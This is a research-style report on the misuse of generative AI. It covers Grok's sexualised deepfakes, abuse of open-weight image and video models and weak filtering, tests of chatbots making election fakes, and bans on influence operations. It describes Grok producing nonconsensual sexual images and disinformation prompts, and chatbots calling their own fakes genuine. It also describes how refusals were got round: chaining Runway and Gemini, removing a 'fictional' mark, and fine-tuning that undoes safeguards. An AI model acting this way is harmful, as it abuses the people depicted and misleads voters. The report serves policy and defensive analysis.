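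Tests of which requests Grok refuses are not affected by the fading of the trend, because their results don't depend on how many people are asking. After the second limit, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In a separate test by Reuters reporters, Grok kept making sexualised images of a man after they told it that he had seen the pictures and was crying. Grok declined some requests but described them as inappropriate in only seven cases. In other cases it gave a generic error or no answer, so the reporters could not always tell whether a safeguard had worked or the system had failed.

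The data from February and March also suggest that the filter was narrow. Swimwear featured in 5.2% of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, and other sexualised changes of outfit were far more common. This pattern would fit xAI having focused on the bikini pictures that made the news, but there is no comparable January figure to confirm this.

By June, filters added since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people in images, researchers told the magazine WIRED, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Such images had also become noticeably rarer on X. Fading interest cannot explain the whole decline, because users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining that stricter moderation blocked what they still wanted to make. WIRED nevertheless found dozens of sexualised images and videos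 from Grok Imagine, including photorealistic ones of famous women, as well as fully explicit videos of women who appeared to be synthetic.

Most of the remaining problem lay outside the public account. AI Forensics and WIRED had found in January that Grok's app and website could produce far more explicit material than Grok on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. The limits blocked a larger share of requests to the public account but covered the company's other products poorly, so a blocked user could switch to one of those. No one has measured how many did. The limits very probably reduced the public undressing of real people on X by a large amount, but there is no good estimate of their effect on the total number of victims.

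Account bans might have removed a good part of what remained. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, or about 34 each. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* likewise found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse on 7 January, and identified full or partial location data for 20 of the worst repeat offenders.

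According to the same report, ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which have basic safeguards, have been "far less visibly abused at scale". This supports the view that ordinary filters would have prevented much of the January surge. However, those tools mostly return images in private, where outsiders cannot count them, which weakens this evidence.

### Generating and posting in one act

Someone who makes an intimate deepfake with a separate tool still has to decide to publish it, which the man in Minneapolis apparently never did. Grok posts the finished picture immediately, so an impulsive user has no later chance to reconsider. The picture appears in front of an existing audience, which often includes the person in the photo. Other users can also see which requests succeed, which probably helped the trend spread.

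X also lost a chance to check the image. It had mainly found child sexual abuse material by hash matching, which misses newly edited pictures. A human moderator might have caught some of these, but X's safety staff had almost no say over Grok's posts.

The resulting scale was new. According to Conger and colleagues, MrDeepFakes at its peak hosted 43,000 videos depicting 3,800 people, while Grok, by their conservative estimate, was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. The comparison is rough because a video takes more effort to make than a still image, but the difference is large.

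Fontana and colleagues recommend restoring a pre-publication check of the whole exchange. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that developers can certainly build a system that scans photos for children and makes the model more cautious when it finds them. The drawbacks are slower responses, more computation and some refusals of harmless requests.

Merging the making and spreading of images did help prevention in one way, because xAI could stop both by changing a single account. No developer can do that when users take the file elsewhere. Outsiders could also see and count the abuse, and none of the four measurements would have been possible if the images had stayed in a private app.

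### Investigations and lawsuits

The main European cases are still undecided. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its evidence against the company. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court could order internet providers to block the site.

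The law has much the same gap as the January limits. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images because the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has opened its own investigation.

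The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the EU case on 26 January. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. Vergnolle treated the case as still open on 3 December. She found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week, and she questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones.

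By June, Canada's privacy commissioner had preliminarily found that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in protections from the start. The commissioner had also seen no evidence that the new restrictions worked, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

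In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued that month, alleging negligence over explicit deepfakes of her. A lawsuit reported in September accuses the company of training its model on child sexual abuse material. Spider's Web's *Musk ma poważny problem. Grok przerabiał zdjęcia, posypały się pozwy* (2026) reports that more victims had gone to court by November. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February, told potential investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for pending legal claims, including some over Grok.

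xAI has also gone to court itself. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, and it has challenged Minnesota's ban on nudification tools.

### Outside pressure and internal review

The order of events suggests that outside pressure produced most of the change. Internal warnings in 2025 did not stop the launch. By 5 January, India's technology ministry had ordered a full review of Grok, Ofcom had made "urgent contact" with Musk's companies, and a European Commission spokesman had called the images illegal. The subscription rule followed within days. The block on undressing edits came two days after Ofcom opened its formal case.

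The block by location is stronger evidence than the timing that X was not acting mainly on its own safety review. X said it applied the block in Britain to comply with a law against creating nonconsensual deepfakes, according to TechSpot. A safety review would have given it little reason to make the protection depend on the user's country.

An xAI employee replied to a complaint on 1 January that the team was looking into tighter safeguards. No published document records why management acted when it did. The company had commercial incentives not to tighten safeguards. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, and X's head of product boasted on 6 January of the highest engagement in the company's history.

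Later fixes also came after outsiders raised problems. When Ofcom told X that some unverified accounts could reach age-restricted pornography, a fault unrelated to Grok, the company corrected it immediately. Some of the sexualised material that WIRED found in June became unavailable after the magazine asked about it.

xAI did advertise new safety jobs after the scandal, but it also lost senior people. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation, followed in March. One former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, a remark that The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeats. Regulators and reporters could make up for some of that weakness, but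 only after they had seen the damage. Grok had posted more than 4 million images by the time the first limit took effect.

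## What developers of open-weight image and video models can still prevent

Unlike xAI, the developer of an open-weight model can't reduce abuse by changing how one account behaves. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that a company can ask for contact details and agreement to a usage policy before users download a model, but can't enforce anything afterwards. Lasting protection has to be built into the weights at release or come from the websites that share the model and the services built on it.

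### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 four months later. Both models could turn a short description into a nearly photographic picture, but the companies handled sexual content very differently, as Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe in *Video Deepfake Abuse*.

OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers. It removed explicit images from the training data, blocked prompts that asked for explicit content or named celebrities, and checked the generated images. Users had to register, and OpenAI suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit images past these filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of particular people on a large scale.

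Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a huge, lightly cleaned collection of web images that contained pornography and some child sexual abuse material. It then let anyone download the model, along with a separate filter for explicit output that users could switch off. Within months, online communities had formed to make intimate deepfakes with the model, at first mostly of celebrities. New software then let users teach the model a private person's face from a few photos. In September 2023, 34 services that digitally undress people in photos had more than 24 million visitors, according to the research company Graphika.

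This contrast suggests that OpenAI's safeguards prevented a lot of abuse, but it can't show which ones mattered, because the two models differed in access, training data and filtering all at once. Outside programmers could also build on Stable Diffusion in ways DALL-E 2 did not allow. Abuse of Stable Diffusion was easier to see as well, since people shared their models and instructions in public, while only OpenAI could see what DALL-E 2 users typed. The problem also predates Stable Diffusion, as the undressing app DeepNude already had tens of thousands of users in 2019.

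### Reports of AI-generated child abuse material

Reports to child-protection hotlines also rose steeply after 2022. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of more than 440,000 for the first half of 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, reported that photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. The 26,362% increase is so large partly because the starting number was tiny.

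The hotlines are handling far more AI material than before, but their figures don't measure how much exists or how many people make it. NCMEC's count includes grooming guides and undressing apps as well as images. US law requires platforms to report abuse material when they become aware of it, so a company that starts scanning more files will raise the total even if offenders do nothing new. Images that stay on a private computer may never be counted.

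The published counts are also inconsistent. Kale and colleagues give 7,000 reports for 2023 and 2024, about a tenth of the sum of the other two yearly figures. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites over 30,000 reports in 2025 of users trying to generate abuse material with uploaded images or prompts. That is only about 7% of the number Kale and colleagues give for half of that year, so most of the reports in their count probably concern something else.

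Surveys come closer to measuring prevalence. In a survey by the child-protection organisation Thorn, 1 in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes.

### Stable Diffusion with filtered training data

Stability AI's next release allows a fairer comparison, since it and its predecessor were both open-weight and came from the same company. The company filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, but appears to have gone back to training on explicit images for SDXL, released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched for all three generations on Civitai, a website where people share models and AI-made images. Many of the models there are fine-tuned, meaning someone has trained an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

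| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits for three explicit search terms | At least 179,345 | 128 | At least 300,000 |
| Explicit fine-tuned models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Explicit models per 100 non-explicit ones | 49 | 20 | 69 |

The number of explicit models fell 99.5%, from 37,075 for version 1 to 186 for version 2, but this overstates the effect of filtering because few people built anything on version 2. The ratios imply about 76,000 non-explicit models for version 1 and only 930 for version 2. Relative to non-explicit models, explicit ones became about 60% less common.

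Filtering probably also made version 2 less popular. Reddit users complained that the model couldn't produce explicit content, although they also found it poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model's architecture may have contributed to its unpopularity.

Filtering version 2 may have prevented very little harm. Stability AI could not recall version 1, so probably almost everyone who wanted explicit images kept using it until SDXL arrived. Filtering version 1 would have prevented much more, because users then had no comparable free model to return to. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff point out in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) that many older, unfiltered models are still available and that some developers still don't filter their data.

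### The video models that people use for explicit content

Video generators have since become about as accessible as image generators became in 2022. To find out which ones people use for abuse, Kamachee and colleagues chose ten families of open-weight video models, each including a model downloaded more than 10,000 times in the previous month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They searched for the models' names in three explicit and three ordinary Reddit communities, each with over 100,000 members, and calculated each family's share of the results.

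Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion had 46% of the hits in the explicit communities and Alibaba's Wan 2.x had 40%, for a total of 86%. In the other communities, they had 24% and 16%.

The pattern was weaker on Civitai, where Wan was used for 94% of explicit videos but also 91% of the others, so its explicit share largely reflects its overall popularity. Kamachee and colleagues also list HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately explicit, but each had a larger share of explicit videos than of other videos in only one of three searches.

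For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers did not search for nonconsensual imagery. They assumed that a model popular for explicit content in general is also popular for intimate deepfakes. This proxy is a weak point because a lot of AI pornography shows invented people or cartoon characters, and a search hit may be a question rather than a video. The researchers saw no sign that the leading models were used especially for cartoons. But their separate check on Grok's video generator shows that the proxy is a poor early warning. In November 2025 Grok was under-represented in the explicit communities, and a few weeks later users flooded X with sexualised pictures made with its image-editing feature.

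Evidence from actual abuse supports the finding about Wan. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes that users of the anonymous forum 4chan posted between late January and early March 2026. A commercial detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and about 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family. Since all other models would account for at most about a third of the videos, the Reddit searches may have exaggerated the role of Stable Video Diffusion, or users may have switched to other models since. The detector can be wrong, and the data come from only one forum. The researchers estimate that 55.8% of the deepfakes showed people who were not celebrities.

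Only two of the ten developers reported any filtering to prevent such use. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence about filtering explicit training data, and the makers of CogVideoX told Kamachee and colleagues by email that they had done some filtering and testing, without giving details. None of the ten described testing a model after it had been fine-tuned for harmful use, although much of the misuse involves models fine-tuned this way. Five of the licences prohibited nonconsensual intimate imagery, including the one for Stable Video Diffusion, the model with the largest share of explicit hits on Reddit.

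### The limits of data filtering

Deleting known child abuse images from the training data is not enough, because image generators can combine things they have learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained models on photos of blonde people and separate photos of people in glasses. The models could then produce blonde people in glasses, although no training picture showed both. A model that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography may be able to combine those as well. Child-safety groups therefore advise developers to remove depictions of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content.

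Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether filtering images of children out of training data works. They used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse material. First they compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in a dataset. The best one found 94% of the images that contained children, and wrongly flagged 35% of those that did not. If 7% of a dataset of 2 billion images showed children, it would miss more than 8 million of them.

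Creţu and colleagues then trained matching models on filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made the target image harder to get, but a user still had a high probability of success within 12 prompts. The children in these pictures looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. Someone with the weights could remove almost all of the protection with a short period of further training. Further training could succeed even when the filter had missed nothing. They conclude that current methods of filtering out children give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

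The difference arises partly because a closed service can monitor repeated attempts. Suppose filtering raises the number of prompts a user needs from 2 to 12, and the developer has a 30% chance of detecting each attempt. The developer would then catch about 99% of such users before they finished, compared with 51% without the filter. Nobody monitors the attempts when the model runs on a private computer, so the ten extra prompts take the user only a little more time.

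Filtering also made the models worse at innocent tasks. They had trouble producing playgrounds, and prompts for "woman" or "mother" became less likely to produce young women. In one dataset, the detector deleted 27% of all images, though children appeared in only about 7%. A more drastic filter can work better. In an earlier experiment, researchers removed every person from a training set and could not prompt the resulting model to produce any images of people. However, few users would want a general-purpose image generator that cannot depict people.

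The finding that filtering gives open-weight models no protection is compatible with how rarely people used Stable Diffusion 2 for explicit content, because the studies measured different things. Creţu and colleagues tested whether a capable attacker could restore what the filter had removed, while the Civitai counts show what a large community bothered to do. That community could also easily use version 1 instead. Without an unfiltered model, someone would have had more reason to retrain version 2 and share the result, and then nobody else would have needed the skill to retrain it.

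### Removing a concept after training

Developers can also suppress a capability once the model has learned it. One approach, called concept removal or unlearning, changes the weights so that prompts for explicit images produce something harmless. Another alters the component that interprets the prompt, so that it doesn't pass sexual meaning on to the image generator. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) compares its own method with an existing one of each kind. Both kinds of change are part of the model, so they are harder to remove than the separate filter that came with Stable Diffusion 1.

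Most of these methods are still fragile. Kamachee and colleagues cite several studies in which unusual prompts or a little further training partly restored the missing concept. Newer methods are designed to make relearning difficult. In one test, a treated model resisted up to 2,500 training steps (updates to its weights) on explicit images but could still learn from harmless ones. This makes misuse harder, but a determined user could keep training. None of the ten video developers reported using any method of this type.

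Protecting a model against training on child abuse material is even harder. The developer usually has to train the defence on examples of what it should block, but the law generally forbids developers to have this material. Kale and colleagues would like models that users could fine-tune on adult content or on pictures of children, but not on both together. Researchers have barely begun to study how to build such models.

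Developers also often can't check directly whether a defence works. Deliberately generating child abuse material is illegal in the United States even as a safety test, so some companies test harmless substitutes and others avoid the subject. Good results on a substitute such as glasses may not carry over to nudity. England and Wales passed a law in 2026 that lets the government authorise approved organisations to run tests that generate such material, but according to Mai and colleagues it is not yet in operation. The United States has no equivalent law.

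Staged release avoids some of these problems. The developer first offers the model only through its own service, watches how people try to misuse it, and fixes what it can before publishing the weights. This costs money and delays the release, which small companies and universities may find difficult. It also won't reveal everything people will do once they can retrain the model.

### From an open model to an undressing app

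The man in Minneapolis didn't have to download or retrain a model, because a website did the work for him. Such a service depends on many other companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind AI-made intimate imagery into 11 categories with five roles.

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative models; apps, websites and other interfaces |
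| Distribution | Social media, pornography sites and other channels |
| Discovery | Deepfake communities; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms that host models and code; service providers such as cloud hosts |
| Payment | Payment processors |

In a typical chain, a developer might train a model on images from the web and publish it on a developer platform. Someone else fine-tunes it to remove clothing. An app operator then adds a photo upload page, rents hosting, advertises on social media and takes card payments.

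Large companies provide hosting, sign-in or app distribution for many of these services. In an audit of 85 undressing sites, Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and 53 let users sign in through Google. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in pictures. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, though some presumably wanted them for other features. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. Pressure on suppliers can have large effects, as when MrDeepFakes closed after a service provider withdrew.

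Nobody knows how far model developers could reduce this trade. Ding and colleagues know of no study that shows which models the undressing apps run on. If most of the apps use a few open-weight families, better safeguards in the next generation of those models might eventually weaken the apps. But the apps could keep running their current models for as long as customers were satisfied with the results.

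The apps matter because many people who want intimate deepfakes can't make them on their own. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 posts on 4chan from June to November 2025. Their software identified 17,702 requests for generated images but found replies that fulfilled only 62 of them. The true number is likely to be higher, since the software missed some replies and could not see private chats, but most of the requests probably went unfulfilled. On Reddit, the researchers found people discussing or promoting 54 commercial undressing apps, which offer intimate deepfakes to anyone with a photo.

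Legislators have mostly targeted the people who make or share the images. Of 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only five explicitly covered technology companies. Arkansas's attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Minnesota's newer ban covers undressing apps and websites but not the underlying models. England and Wales have outlawed image generators made with the intention of producing abuse, but that intention would be hard to prove against the developer of a general-purpose model.

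### Model hosts as a second control point

Websites that share models could interrupt this chain before anyone builds an app. Many of the files they host are adapters, small add-ons that teach a general model a style, a pose or one person's face. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026), a study of paid requests on Civitai, cites earlier research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of real people. These models had been downloaded almost 15 million times, and 96% of them targeted women.

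They examined 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025, in which users offered payment for a particular image or model. Almost half were for explicit content. Depictions of real people accounted for 323 requests, 299 non-explicit and 24 explicit, and 289 of the 323 targeted women. The low number of requests for explicit depictions of real people is only partly reassuring, because someone who orders an adapter for ordinary portraits can later use it for pornography.

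In August 2024, Civitai banned paid requests for content depicting real people, but the requests continued. The site also displayed a notice that only non-explicit images of real people were allowed. It appeared on 86% of the non-explicit requests for real people but on only 58% (14 of 24) of the explicit ones.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new regulations, Civitai banned all models of real people. The news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the trade in nonconsensual pornography. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months. If most of the 35,000 deepfake models had been on Civitai, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. This estimate is rough because the two counts come from different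 investigations.

Medeiros and colleagues report that 4chan users mentioned models and related tools more often in July and August 2025, and suggest that Civitai's ban may have pushed activity to 4chan. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't show how much people discussed such tools before it.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied re-hosting on a larger scale. Across eight sites, they found 23,947 models with descriptions advertising a use that at least one major host prohibits or restricts. About 41% were copies that one site had taken from another. The total counts each version and copy separately and includes copyright infringement, so it is much larger than the number of deepfake tools. About 76% of the models were advertised as producing sexual content, often of fictional characters, and 935 as producing the likeness of real people.

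Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, shortly before the ban on real people. The next day, users copied many models from Civitai to an archive site that publishes no content policy. New harmful models kept appearing on Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 in April and 446 in May. By May 2026, the archive listed 8,318 models in the study's harmful categories, of which Civitai had removed 997 (12%) from its own site. To know how often removal fails, researchers would also need to count the removed models that are no longer available anywhere.

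The archive relies heavily on Hugging Face to store its files, and Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these to 424 accounts. Hugging Face could remove many of the copies by reviewing those accounts. The researchers also recommend that hosts share lists of removed models so that others can block copies by hash matching.

Kamachee and colleagues expect this kind of friction to be especially useful against intimate deepfakes, because many people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill. As evidence, they cite research on piracy in which removing links to pirated copies from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. This is better evidence for action by hosts and search engines than for filtering training data, since the piracy measures worked by making the material harder to find. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally,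 while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative and may keep looking.

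## Refusals and account bans against election fakes and influence operations

The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it after release, but the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok handle every request on their own servers. They can refuse to make an election fake and ban people who use their products for propaganda. Outside researchers have tested the refusals, but nearly all the evidence on bans comes from the companies themselves.

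### Six chatbots and familiar conspiracy theories

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested text and images between February and August 2026 for its study *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*. The text part covered Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) says he and his colleagues took claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens from the profiles and posts of election deniers, and pressed again when a chatbot disagreed.

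All six chatbots rejected every conspiracy theory. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, had expected worse because chatbots tend to flatter people and drift towards agreeing with them. He told Hendrix (2026) in the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that the answers often praised the user's patriotism but still presented the facts.

The supporting details were much less reliable. A third of the responses contained a factual error, a third contained a broken link or misleading citation, and half had at least one of these faults, so about a sixth had both. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken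 down. A separate audit that Bode and Groome describe found that most answers about when, where and how to vote were 92% to 95% accurate, with lower scores in Spanish. Both results can be right because one bad link in a long answer was enough to count against a chatbot in the Brennan study.

Fact-checkers had been debunking these theories for years, so the chatbots had plenty of material to draw on. New accusations are harder for chatbots to handle. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The next morning, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the claim to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Gemini had been one of the six chatbots with a perfect record on the old theories,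 but no authoritative rebuttal of the new claim existed yet for any of them to find.

### Fake ballots and government memos

In the second part of the study, the researchers tried to make false evidence for the same theories. They first asked chatbots how to word prompts for convincing pictures, and all of the chatbots helped. They then asked for 100 ready-made prompts to paste into an image generator. Most of the chatbots refused, explaining that complying would help spread disinformation.

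Grok generated the 100 prompts, along with a warning that some of them could lead to civil unrest and a note that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Norden suspects it was relying on its system prompt, the standing instructions xAI publishes, which forbid things like help with nuclear weapons. In a more recent run, Grok no longer gave this reason but still generated the prompts.

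Every image, video and audio tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes. One picture showed a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, and another showed a raid on a voter registration drive. A forged memo on federal letterhead reported millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added government seals or real officials without being asked.

This finding shows that none of the tools is safe, but not how they compare. Norden told Hendrix that each one made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, which could describe a tool that blocked 90 of the 100 prompts or one that blocked 10. In an older test, from 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran 40 prompts on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator and got election disinformation in 41% of cases, according to its report *Fake Image Factories*. The prompts and the tools have both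 changed since, so the two tests can't show whether refusals have improved.

The chatbots probably did better with text because they could compare each claim with a public record. An image generator has much less information for judging a request. Many states let voters give their ballots to someone else to return, so a picture of a person with several ballots at a drop box could illustrate an accurate article. It becomes disinformation when someone captions it as fraud, and the developer never sees the caption. This is the missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Missing context is a weaker excuse for the memo, since few people have an honest need for a realistic forgery on a federal agency's letterhead.

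Several of the refusals were also easy to undo, in two cases with one extra request to a different model. When the researchers asked Runway's tool for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. They uploaded that picture to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, and it did. The slower "thinking" version of ChatGPT would make a Homeland Security memo only with a mark saying it was fictional, and would not remove the mark. The faster version removed it on request.

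### The October retest

The Brennan Center repeated its image tests on six generators in October, shortly before the midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that one company made significant progress, two made convincing fakes easier to produce, and the rest changed little.

| Generator | First tests, 2026 | October 2026 |
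|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes; the fast version removed the "fictional" mark from a memo | Made cartoons; the slower version refused the memo outright |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with no visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
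| Three others | Made convincing fakes | Little change |

OpenAI's change is a sensible compromise. People can still get a picture about election fraud for a joke or a lesson, but it will be a cartoon, which is poor evidence that fraud took place. The change also shows that the other companies could do more without much inconvenience to ordinary users.

The title of the Brennan Center's own account of the retest, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), overstates the results. Two generators got worse, one got better, and the comparison covers only two rounds of tests. The Meta AI result is also weak evidence by itself, because image generators can respond differently to the same prompt on different tries. If a generator always had a 50% chance of refusing a certain prompt, one test in April and one in October would still show a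 refusal followed by an image a quarter of the time. The missing watermark on Gemini's pictures is better evidence, since Google presumably adds or omits it by policy.

Norden suggests one reason most companies did so little. AI companies signed a joint agreement in Munich on protecting elections before the 2024 elections, but he says its website now seems to have disappeared and he has seen no recent reports on how well the companies are keeping their promises.

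### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

A voter who doubts a picture may well ask a chatbot about it, so the researchers gave the fakes back to the chatbots and asked whether the images were authentic. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves. Some described fakes as photographs taken by real people or linked them to events the chatbots had made up.

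Since August, California has required large AI companies to label the images they generate, but most chatbots still don't look for the labels, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026). Norden found one exception, Gemini, which began to read the information attached to image files after the law took effect. Its answers became more accurate and more cautious. When it found no label, it told users that this did not settle whether the image was AI-generated.

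These errors may do more damage than a refusal to answer. If someone is unsure about a picture of dumped ballots and a chatbot wrongly identifies it as a genuine news photograph, they are worse off than before they asked.

### How OpenAI found a network of invented journalists

A refusal depends on a single request, and a propagandist's requests usually look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the activity the company investigates in a "gray zone", where translating a text or building a website could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes one such case. China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and a set of probably fake X accounts posted them next to links to real news stories. No filter could reasonably have blocked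 the comments, because people sincerely hold that opinion and the deception lay in who was posting it.

Investigators look at what an account does over time and where its output ends up. One operation, which the industry calls STORM-2035, prompted ChatGPT in Persian for batches of short comments in English and Spanish. The comments then appeared on X from accounts posing as residents of the countries concerned, according to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025). Other companies supply part of the evidence. When OpenAI first banned this group in 2024, Microsoft had already identified some of its websites. OpenAI shared its findings, and Meta confirmed that a related Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024).

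On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced a larger Iranian case in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. The operators had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists, each supposedly from a Western country, and to write long articles for them. One persona, Ervin B. Hoskins, was presented as an American freelance writer and had accounts on X and Instagram. X's transparency data showed that his account was connecting through an Android app for West Asia, and Instagram's placed his account in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

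OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, and the persona's social media accounts appear to have been suspended too. By then, about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets had published almost 100 of the articles. The earliest that OpenAI found dated from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, and the pace picked up after the war between the United States and Iran began. Ahmed writes that OpenAI "detected and stopped" the effort to place these stories, but the operators had been placing them for about 15 months. On its six-point severity scale, OpenAI gave this campaign and a Russian operation announced the same day scores of 4 and 5, the first high-impact cases it has reported, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*.

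The ban could only prevent later articles. The network had averaged six to seven a month, so the ban prevented about 40 if losing ChatGPT stopped the network for half a year, but only one or two if the operators switched to another model within a week. Publishing the names of the seven personas may have done more, because editors who read the report can now reject anything under those bylines.

### Why bans give no prevention rate

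OpenAI can count only the influence operations it finds, so it can't calculate what share of them it prevents. The cases it publishes may also be atypical, because skilled operators are presumably harder to find than careless ones.

Researchers could estimate the number of hidden operations if two companies searched independently. Ecologists do this with animals, by catching a sample twice and counting how many turn up both times:

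total ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

If OpenAI found 20 operations, a social network found 30, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60. The two companies would have found 40 different operations between them, leaving 20 undiscovered. The method works only if one company's discoveries don't help the other. In practice, companies exchange leads, as OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta did over STORM-2035. Sharing leads increases the overlap, which makes the estimated total too small, but it is still worth doing because it catches more propagandists.

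Banned groups also come back. OpenAI removed STORM-2035 in August 2024 and had to remove it again by June 2025. Stop News, a Russian operation that OpenAI had written about in October 2024, was using the company's models again a year later. OpenAI (2025) found that this group had also tried to make videos for YouTube and TikTok with other companies' tools, but could not confirm which ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that a single operation may use different models for different tasks.

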